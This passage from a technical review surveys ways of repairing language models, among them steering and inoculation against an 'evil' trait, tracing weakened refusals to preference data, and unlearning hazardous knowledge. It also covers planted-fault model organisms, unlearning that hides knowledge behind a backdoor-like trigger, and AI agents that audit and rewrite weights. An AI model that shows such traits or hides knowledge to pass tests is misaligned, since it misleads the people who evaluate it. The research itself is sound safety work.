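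Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that GPT-4.1-mini could score for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. The same data also taught the model a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each method so that both interfered about equally with learning this habit.

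| Result after training | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score, moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score, strongly evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Text in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

The two methods protected the model from the evil trait about equally well, and both blocked roughly half of what it would have learned about writing in capitals, which was harmless. Stronger settings prevented the evil trait almost completely but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. Random vectors and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, so the content of the vector or prompt matters.

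In other models and for other traits, the inoculation prompt often did as well as preventative steering or better. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with preventative steering. If the goal is only to prevent unwanted traits, a sentence in the prompt is a strong alternative to a steering vector, which requires access to the model's internals.

Preventative steering did better than inoculation prompting when the model already had the trait. The researchers took a model already trained on the strongly evil data and trained it further on the same data. Steering left its trait score 61 points lower than training without a defence, while three varied inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt works better than three varied ones, but it still removed far less of an existing trait than steering did. The study did not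 test corrective examples on this model, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred might have worked.

Grant and colleagues also tested the explanation. Without a defence, the training signal pointed slightly along the evil vector. Preventative steering made it point the other way, and inoculation reduced its component along the vector almost to zero. When the researchers forced the signal to point away from evil at every layer, one pass through the evil data gave a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. But removing the signal along that vector left the score at 89.6. This suggests that CAFT's effect on the training signal is not enough to make it work. Hiding the concept from later layers, or removing several directions at once, may matter more.

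### Copying seventeen heads from the base model

Developers who fine-tune a model often still have the version they started from. In August 2026, a researcher used such an original to repair a faulty fine-tuned model with a method based on activation patching. The faulty model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a small LoRA that made it give bad medical advice. The repair runs both models on the same question and copies the outputs of selected components from the original into the faulty model.

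The search began with 1,008 components, of which 784 were attention heads and 224 were slices of the MLPs. The researcher used the LoRA's weights to measure how much it had changed each component and kept the 200 it had changed most, then copied these into the faulty model one at a time and measured how far each moved it towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. The researcher built up a set from the best ones, adding a component only if it improved the set's score without lowering a score on school science questions too far. The search ended with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

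An external language model then judged the written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |
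| One feature removed | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The method in the last row used a feature from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but learns from two models at once. Every method kept a perfect score on the science questions.

Copying the heads nearly restored the original model's behaviour. It produced only four more safe answers than putting three examples in the prompt, which could easily be chance, but the drop from nine unsafe answers to one is less likely to be. The choice of heads also mattered. On the multiple-choice questions, the chosen set changed the score by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. However, the chosen set also raised the science score by 4.3, so part of its effect may not be specific to medicine.

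The evidence is limited because each result comes from one random seed and a few dozen questions, and the experiment had no fine-tuning baseline. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the repair raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the researcher changed a search setting for that model.

The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether copying heads can remove the side effects of fine-tuning while keeping a useful skill. The fine-tuning had taught the model only bad medical advice, which the repair removed. Nothing it taught was worth keeping, so a developer who had the original model could use that instead, or switch off the LoRA. The method also requires running two models at once, which takes a lot of compute, and the researcher has not yet built a version that writes the repair into the weights.

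### Tracing weakened refusals to preference data

Emergent misalignment usually comes from data that researchers have made bad on purpose. Goodfire looked for an accidental fault in Olmo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. Olmo trains first on example answers, then on preference pairs using DPO. After the DPO stage, Olmo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they included a formatting instruction. One such request was for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor.

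Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how Xiao and Aranguri traced this behaviour to individual preference pairs. They first collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. Let ā(y) be the earlier model's average activation on an answer y. The method then computes

b = average of [ā(answer after DPO) − ā(answer before DPO)]

dᵢ = ā(preferred answer in pair i) − ā(rejected answer in pair i)

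and ranks the training pairs by the cosine similarity of dᵢ and b. A high score means that the pair rewards the same kind of change that the model went through. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused it.

The researchers removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and repeated the DPO training, which cut the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering scores in mathematics, following instructions or answering harmless requests. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The researchers also used the ranking to identify the four worst of the twenty language models that had generated the data. Simply leaving out everything from those four cut the behaviour by 84%, the largest reduction of the three.

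Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with simpler filters. They had GPT-5-mini score every answer for toxicity and ranked the pairs by the difference in score. They also tried a gradient-based method and random removal. GPT-5-mini and the gradient-based method did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini, not counting the work of building the probe.

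The comparison still gave the probe a slight advantage, because its 150 examples captured the exact behaviour the researchers wanted to remove, whereas GPT-5-mini looked for toxicity in general. GPT-5-mini might have ranked the pairs better if prompted to find those that reward compliance with a harmful request.

In June 2026 Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* extended the approach to faults that nobody had yet noticed, applying it to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. The method groups SAE features into clusters and checks which clusters are more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones. According to Bhalla and colleagues, these differences explained 90% of the variation in how the clusters changed after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker, at 58%.

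DPO weakened refusals, as the analysis had predicted. Some of the preference pairs responsible presented a harmful request as fiction, for example by asking the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer, and the preferred answer complied. The clusters also revealed faults that hardly anyone would test for. For example, one group of pairs taught the model to write stories about people who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

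Ai2 points out that this work depended on access to the individual answers, the intermediate models and the training recipe, which most developers don't publish. In separate work, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels also found that Olmo 3's safety-related values weaken during DPO, and they could predict changes in its values from activations on the data.

To fix the refusals, Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples, steering during training, and reward shaping, which subtracts a score s for an unwanted concept from the reward r:

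r′ = r − λs

Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the results omit it. The main comparison didn't include a filter based on an LLM judge, so it can't show that this more elaborate method works better than asking another model to find the bad examples.

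Faults tied to particular kinds of prompt were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four, including flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions and invented links on sensitive subjects. Only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and some remained.

### When a simpler filter wins

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested filtering methods on a dataset in which they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before training.

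| Filter | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found nearly all the bad examples and beat every method that used the model's internals. This is an easy case for a judge, since risky financial advice looks different from ordinary conversation. The probe was the second-best filter and costs much less to run.

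Rosser and Lee then studied seven habits that Olmo 3 shows after learning from example answers, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Except on refusals, no filter consistently beat removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns being valid, yet removing the 10% that a filter ranked highest didn't make the model say so less often. Training only on programming problems also produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character that almost any further training brings out.

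Rosser and Lee's results on formatting seem to conflict with Goodfire's. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the examples, which didn't reduce bold type at all, while Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire found that removing formatting tokens from preference data could bring it back to its level before DPO. The two teams studied different stages of training, and Rosser and Lee used LoRA on a small sample of the data. Filtering may work only on data from the stage that taught the model the habit. Filtering affected refusals in both studies, which makes them a favourable case for tracing a fault to data.

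### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Many repairs are tested on "model organisms", models that researchers have trained to have a known fault. Researchers usually do this by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the fault alone. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method makes the fault unusually easy to find inside the model.

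The researchers planted three harmless quirks in models with about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made seven versions of each quirk with different training methods, adjusting the training so that all showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they altered part of the original preference data and repeated the model's own DPO stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage. They also trained "student" models on answers from models that already had a quirk.

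Four interpretability tools were then used to look for the quirks. One of them, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the students, but only 5.6% in students whose teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. The realistic versions were nearly always among the hardest to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and that students don't inherit those traces because they learn from the teacher's normal way of writing.

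Earlier work had found that adding unrelated data to the training hid a quirk. Here, it made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The tools worked best when they could compare the model with its original version, which developers of real systems don't always have. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

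The study is also limited by its small models and harmless quirks, and its realistic version changed only one stage of training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether a model with a planted behaviour keeps its general abilities and whether its text and activations still look natural. It lists the *Lottery* among the studies that measured only how often that behaviour appears.

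The objection applies directly to the repair with 17 heads and to much of the work on emergent misalignment, because those models had just gone through narrow fine-tuning. It doesn't apply to Olmo's weakened refusals, which nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues tested only whether tools could find a quirk, so their results don't show whether a repair that removes an ordinary planted fault would also remove the same fault from a student model.

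## Removing hazardous knowledge

A model's knowledge can be a fault even when it is accurate. For instance, a model that has learned a lot of microbiology might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could filter the dangerous material out of the training data and retrain, but this costs too much for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper way to try to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

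After unlearning, a model should fail questions on the hazardous topic, keep its other knowledge, and not regain what was removed after brief retraining. The last requirement matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and train further. Researchers usually check it by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and asking about others that don't follow from them. If the model can answer those too, it probably never lost them.

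Most of the questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The usual set-up, described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), compares accuracy on WMDP with accuracy on MMLU, which measures general knowledge. These two scores cover only the first two tests.

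### Scrambling the activations

The WMDP paper also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies use as a baseline. RMU fine-tunes the weights of three layers on hazardous and ordinary text:

loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model during training, h₀ is the activation in the original model, u is a random unit vector, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps all other activations where they were.

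Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). An activation of (3, 1) on hazardous text adds 9 + 49 = 58 to the loss. If training moves an activation on ordinary text from (2, 2) to (2.1, 2), the squared drift is 0.01, which adds 1 to the loss when α = 100.

RMU works on activations, so it isn't entirely blind, but the developer doesn't need to know what any component does and can choose the layers by trying several. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, RMU greatly reduced correct answers to the biology questions with little effect on unrelated ones. The repaired model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25% before. This may mean that RMU disrupts the model when the topic comes up, although a model that is guessing can also favour one letter.

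### Clamping biology features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to replace RMU with an interpretable method. They used SAE features in two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters each. To make sure a model knew an answer, they kept only questions it got right in all 24 orders of the four options. The older Gemma answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, but only 172 passed this check.

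Their method clamps a feature, which means that whenever the feature is active, it sets the activation f to a fixed negative value −c. If d is the feature's direction, the model's activation x becomes

x′ = x − (f + c)d

With f = 10 and c = 20, this moves x by 30 units against d, whereas ordinary ablation would move it by 10. The difference mattered for one feature, which was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero left the model more than 99% sure of the right answer to a related question, but setting it to about −20 made the model equally sure of a wrong one.

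To unlearn more of the topic, the researchers discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text, then chose the remaining features that were most often active on hazardous text. Clamping 10 to 20 of these in the newer Gemma removed about as much biology knowledge as RMU did. It caused more mistakes than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions but did less damage to the model's prediction of ordinary web text.

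As a control for whether the features' directions mattered, the researchers still used the biology features to determine when to intervene but pushed the activation along random directions. This worked much worse in the newer model but just as well in the older one. The older model's result suggests that the SAE had mainly detected biology questions, and that almost any large push would have disrupted the answer.

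Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model. Farrell and colleagues therefore see clamping as useful mainly when people can access the model only through a company's service.

Several SAE methods from 2025 report better trade-offs, so the first results may reflect how the features were used more than the limits of SAEs in general. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) keeps the clamp but makes it conditional, while *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses SAEs to guide changes to the model's representations. CRISP aims for persistent unlearning, which would address the main weakness of a clamp. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) does not aim for persistence and intervenes while the model runs.

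### Training the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to choose which weights to train. They argue that causal tracing tends to pick out components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Training those components may block one route to the fact but leave it in the activations, where a differently worded question could still reach it. They therefore looked for the MLPs that retrieve the fact.

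Their main test used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. The researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Probing this way wouldn't work for CounterFact, the dataset from the ROME study, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For that dataset, they used path patching to find the components that produce the answer, and then the MLPs that supply those components with information.

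The researchers fine-tuned only the selected MLPs in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In most tests, the model had to learn a false answer, not just forget the true one. The training loss also included other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. As baselines, they separately trained the components found by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, randomly chosen MLPs, all MLPs, and the whole model. Most guided repairs have been tested against weaker controls.

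The researchers edited models to change the sports they associated with 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited with the lookup method gave the new answer more than 40% more often than those edited using other ways of choosing components. The lookup edits also held up best when the researchers retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models repaired with causal tracing regained as much as 63% of the facts, while those repaired at the lookup layers regained about 20%. Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so the lookup models seem to have regained very little.

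Probes supported the explanation. The early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after repairs based on causal tracing, but retained much less information about it after the lookup repair.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. For example, most methods did about equally well when the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf. The retraining test was informative only for individual athletes, because whichever components the researchers had trained, the facts came back too easily in the whole-sport task and hardly at all in CounterFact. Guo and colleagues also didn't test hazardous knowledge, which consists of many connected facts and skills rather than a single sport per person.

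### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact, but a better search might have found a better place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) removed that uncertainty by deciding in advance where the model would store the knowledge.

They first tested three existing localisation methods on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, using questions about fictitious authors. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors (the fixed vectors that neurons add to the model's activations), and training changed only those. Selecting 10% at random gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

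The controlled experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a model on the facts it was supposed to keep.
2. They taught it the facts it would later have to forget, but allowed only a random 10% of the value vectors to change. The new knowledge therefore had to depend on those changes.
3. They tried to remove the knowledge by training either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

The scores below summarise how much a model retained as it forgot more, and higher is better. WGA directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, while NPO and DPO treat them as rejected answers.

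| Training method | Llama, storing region | Llama, other region | OLMo, storing region | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The storing region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues then used a more precise training target: each MLP's output before the model had learned the unwanted facts. The other region could match this target about as well as the storing region. So even perfect localisation didn't improve the trade-off, because changes elsewhere could compensate for what the model had learned.

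This is strong evidence about the first two tests, but Lee and colleagues didn't examine the third. Two models can appear to forget equally well but differ in how easily they relearn. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues tested this in *LACUNA* (2026). They put the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then tried to remove some of those details.

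SimNPO, the strongest existing method tested, removed the details well but didn't single out the weights that stored them. Its localisation score was 0.515, where 0.5 means that a method changes those weights no more than others. A simple method that was given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. After retraining, models edited with this simple method leaked fewer email addresses than those edited with existing methods, but they were no more resistant than SimNPO's to leaking phone numbers and driver's licences.

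Two features of the experiment favour the method that used the known location of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues stored the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't do. Their main comparison also didn't apply the same simple method to an equal number of random weights, the control that undermined the case for localisation in Lee and colleagues' study. The result is still consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that editing the right location can make relearning harder, even if it doesn't improve scores immediately after the repair.

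Successful unlearning may depend as much on how separately a model stores its knowledge as on how well researchers can find it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Boglioni and colleagues held the data and methods fixed and varied only the model. All three unlearning methods gave better trade-offs in models whose unwanted knowledge overlapped less with the rest. They suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during the original training, so that developers don't have to search for it later.

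### Checking whether the knowledge is gone

Interpretability can also help check a repair that didn't use it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), written in Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

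凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, reports that some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual test, about what random guessing would give. But it also reports that Shone and Dunlap found 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer as most likely on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

That count required only the probabilities of the answers, not an analysis of neurons. Studying the neurons helped explain how unlearning hid the models' knowledge. Each neuron has a single value vector, so researchers can study both what activates it and what it contributes to the answer. Comparing neurons before and after unlearning revealed two broad patterns. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the computation. In others, including those trained with SimNPO, the answer seemed to form inside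 the model and was then suppressed near the output.

The first pattern was typical of the methods that did best on the usual test. It also resembles an earlier explanation of RMU that Farrell and colleagues cite, in which the model detects a hazardous prompt and adds a large vector that overwrites its normal activations. Hiding an answer, like clamping, protects much less when a model's weights are public. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also warns that standard tests can overstate forgetting.

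The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), suggests why actual removal is difficult. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and the same neuron can serve unrelated facts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps produce the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching off every neuron involved in a hazardous fact could therefore also damage the model's knowledge of harmless facts.

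Shone and Dunlap also tested how much information about neurons helps in checking other fine-tuned models. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, looked for hidden behaviours in 58 of them. It was right 40% of the time when it saw only their outputs, 61% when it could also steer them along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it was also given information about neurons. Unlike in many repair studies, knowledge of the internals clearly beat a black-box method given to the same auditor.

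### Proving what an edit does

A model can fail every question in a test and still answer one that nobody asked. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, replace the test with a mathematical proof that covers a whole region of inputs. Suppose g_A(x) is the edited model's output for an unwanted skill A, and a positive value means that the skill is still there. The proof must establish that

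g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every input x in the region

A second proof shows that a useful skill B still works throughout its own region. In the language-like models, a region includes token sequences and small changes to the vectors that represent them.

A simple example shows why testing can't provide the same guarantee. Suppose an edited model with a single input x between 0 and 1 computes

g_A(x) = 20[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.6)] − 0.5

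The output is positive between 0.525 and 0.575, and is +0.5 at 0.55. A developer who tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets −0.5 every time and wrongly concludes that the skill is gone. Testing more points wouldn't rule out a remaining skill, because a narrower spike could fit between them. Uddin and colleagues prove that every finite test has this problem if it chooses inputs by a fixed rule and uses only the outputs. Their theorem doesn't cover random testing or methods that inspect the weights.

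Such spikes can also arise by accident. The researchers trained 160 small networks with four or five inputs and found three in which an edit passed thousands of tests even though the skill survived on some inputs. These made up less than two millionths of all possible inputs. An ordinary user would almost never hit one, but an attacker may search for them.

For the smallest models, a solver searches for an input on which the edit fails. If it shows that none exists, the claim is proved. This search is too slow for transformers even slightly larger than one with activations of 8 numbers. For a standard transformer, the researchers instead calculated limits that the output can't cross. This method may fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one. The largest model they handled had two layers, four attention heads and activations of 64 numbers.

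The proofs also allow a strict comparison of edits. In one toy model, ablating the right neurons removed skill A without making skill B any more sensitive to changes in the input, while steering with a difference between averages made B more fragile as the steering got stronger. In one of the transformers, no strength of steering both removed A and preserved B. The researchers didn't compare these edits with fine-tuning, so the results apply only to the choice between guided repairs.

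Certified edits are far from being able to remove hazardous knowledge. In the largest model, the proof covered only tiny changes to the input vectors, and replacing a single token would move the input about 324 times as far as the proof allows. The proofs also apply to fixed weights, so they don't show whether retraining would restore the skill. Most importantly, the skills were exactly defined, such as deciding whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and nobody has a comparable definition of dangerous biological knowledge.

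## AI agents that inspect and rewrite weights

Shone and Dunlap's AI auditor found hidden behaviours more often when it had information about neurons. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT's CSAIL, 2 November 2026) went further and had AI agents write the repair as well. In this method, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights, works out what to change, and changes it without gradient descent. ROME always applies the same formula, but *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming, describes an agent that examines the weights, runs numerical analyses when it needs them, and decides for itself how to edit.

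Repairing a network this way does not prove that an agent understands it. The agent could have found the edit by trial and error, or from some trace of the damage unrelated to what the network computes.

### What the agent sees and may do

Takehi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the agent. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that what Astra could see and do varied between experiments. In some, it received only the raw numbers and no tools. It correctly named the game that each of four networks of 17,253 weights had learned to play. Another network, which drove a simulated car, had never completed its task until Astra rewrote 6,073 of its 171,664 weights.

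For larger models, Astra wrote Python programs that analysed and edited the weights. It could also run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts that it chose. It could not write a training loop or compute gradients, which fine-tuning uses to determine which way to move each weight.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the team with releasing complete logs but notes that the eight experiments vary in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers about toy networks. Astra also failed to tell from the weights alone which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model had learned to agree with its users, though it succeeded once it could look at their attention patterns.

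### Stopping a model from repeating itself

The best-known experiment concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba that often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. On the maths test MATH-500, 93% of its responses reached the 32,768-token limit without a result. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at maths, and their prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem.

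For the repair described in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It then computed a loop direction u by subtracting the model's average activation on the productive texts from its average on the looping texts and scaling the result to unit length.

Astra then edited the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of such a matrix is one neuron's value vector. The edit is

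w′ = w − α(w·u)u

With α = 1 this is ordinary projection, which removes the column's push towards looping. A larger α reverses the push. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and the column w is (3, 1), w extends 2.6 units along u. Setting α to 6 changes w to (−6.36, −11.48), which extends −13 units along u, so the neuron now pushes the model away from looping five times as strongly as it used to push it towards looping.

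Astra tried several versions on training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model, and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that ran out of space fell to 33%. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21% to 62% because looping had spoiled those answers too.

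The edit did not teach the model any maths. Astra's attempt to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, made no meaningful difference. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) also stresses that Qwen's problem was looping, not weak maths, and argues that a skilled human researcher could have done the same work.

### The same repair without an agent

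The edit is closely related to steering. All the edited columns in a layer change by some multiple of u, so the change to the matrix is uvᵀ, where v lists the multiples. For neuron activity h, the layer therefore adds an extra

uvᵀh = (v·h)u

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit always pushes in the same direction, with a strength that depends on which neurons are active. They compare Astra to a clever researcher applying known methods. They found its choice to compute the direction from short invented texts especially good, as this worked much better than computing it from Qwen's real answers.

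Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, but choosing which columns to edit and how strongly took about eight hours. Barry noticed that this choice is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

minimise Σ|vⱼ|, subject to v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

In words, the edit should push hard on looping tokens, barely touch productive ones and be as small as possible. Suppose there are two neurons, with activity (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one. If δ is 4 and ε is 0, the answer is v = (−2, 0), which leaves the second neuron alone. Real tokens conflict, so Barry let the program break constraints at a price. He also replaced Astra's texts with a simple detector that finds repetition in the model's own answers:

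| Repair | Weights changed | School maths (GSM8K) | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Each solution took about a minute. Barry kept the two layers Astra had picked and knew from its work what kind of edit to look for, so the program replaces only part of the search. Still, once someone knows the fault is looping, the repair hardly needs a language model.

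Repairing a model may not require new weights. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that an audit recovered much of Qwen's performance by adjusting its configuration.

### Sixteen more attempts

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable the method is. They gave Astra 50 requests per run to generate answers or measure activations, and up to 300 Python analyses. Across 16 runs, Astra tried to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B on seven benchmarks.

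Astra's results varied widely even when it started from the same model with the same goal. In three runs on maths with the small model, MATH-500 scores rose by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. Astra edited the same matrix each time, but the best run changed 1,023 weights and the worst changed about a million. In six of the 16 runs, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that any edit helped.

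The small model's maths edit also raised its score on science problems by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 it gained from an edit made for those problems. One likely reason is that both edits removed the same obstacle. The 9-billion-parameter model, which already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, gained much less. Astra kept its edits on only three of the seven benchmarks, where scores rose by 1.5 to 3.0 points. Hu and colleagues compared the edited models with the originals, not with fine-tuned ones.

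### Networks that screen radiotherapy requests

By the end of November, other teams had tried the method on robot policies, medical predictors and image classifiers, and several had compared it with other repair methods. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) ran one of the most thorough comparisons in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. Their networks check whether a request for a head-and-neck radiotherapy plan breaks any of four rules and so must go to a physicist instead of automated planning. Most of the networks had only 433 parameters.

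The researchers planted faults in the networks through the training data. In some, for example, every training request that broke the rule about the jawbone also broke another rule, so the network learned to ignore the jawbone. Claude Opus 5.5 then received the written rules and the weights, with no data, tools or code. It had to decide whether a fault existed, describe it and return the smallest repair.

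One fault shows how little a repair may need to change. The network should send a request to a physicist if the planned limit on the dose to the spinal cord is lower than the anatomy allows. Faulty networks did so only when the gap was more than about 3 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose). A neuron that measures the gap computes

max(0, w × gap/10 + b)

and switches on when the gap exceeds −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.52, that happens at 2.6 Gy. Changing b to 0 moves the point to 0 Gy, which repairs the neuron by changing one number.

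Claude found and repaired 16 of the 18 planted faults. The researchers compared its repairs with fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests and with a script that already knew which rule had failed:

| Repair | Faults repaired | Parameters changed (of 433) | Correct decisions made wrong (of about 420,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 16 of 18 | median 3, at most 53 | none in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
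| Fine-tuning, constant step size | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | median 32, at most 2,538 |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | median 3, at most 114 |
| Script | 18 of 18 | not given | none in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the rest |

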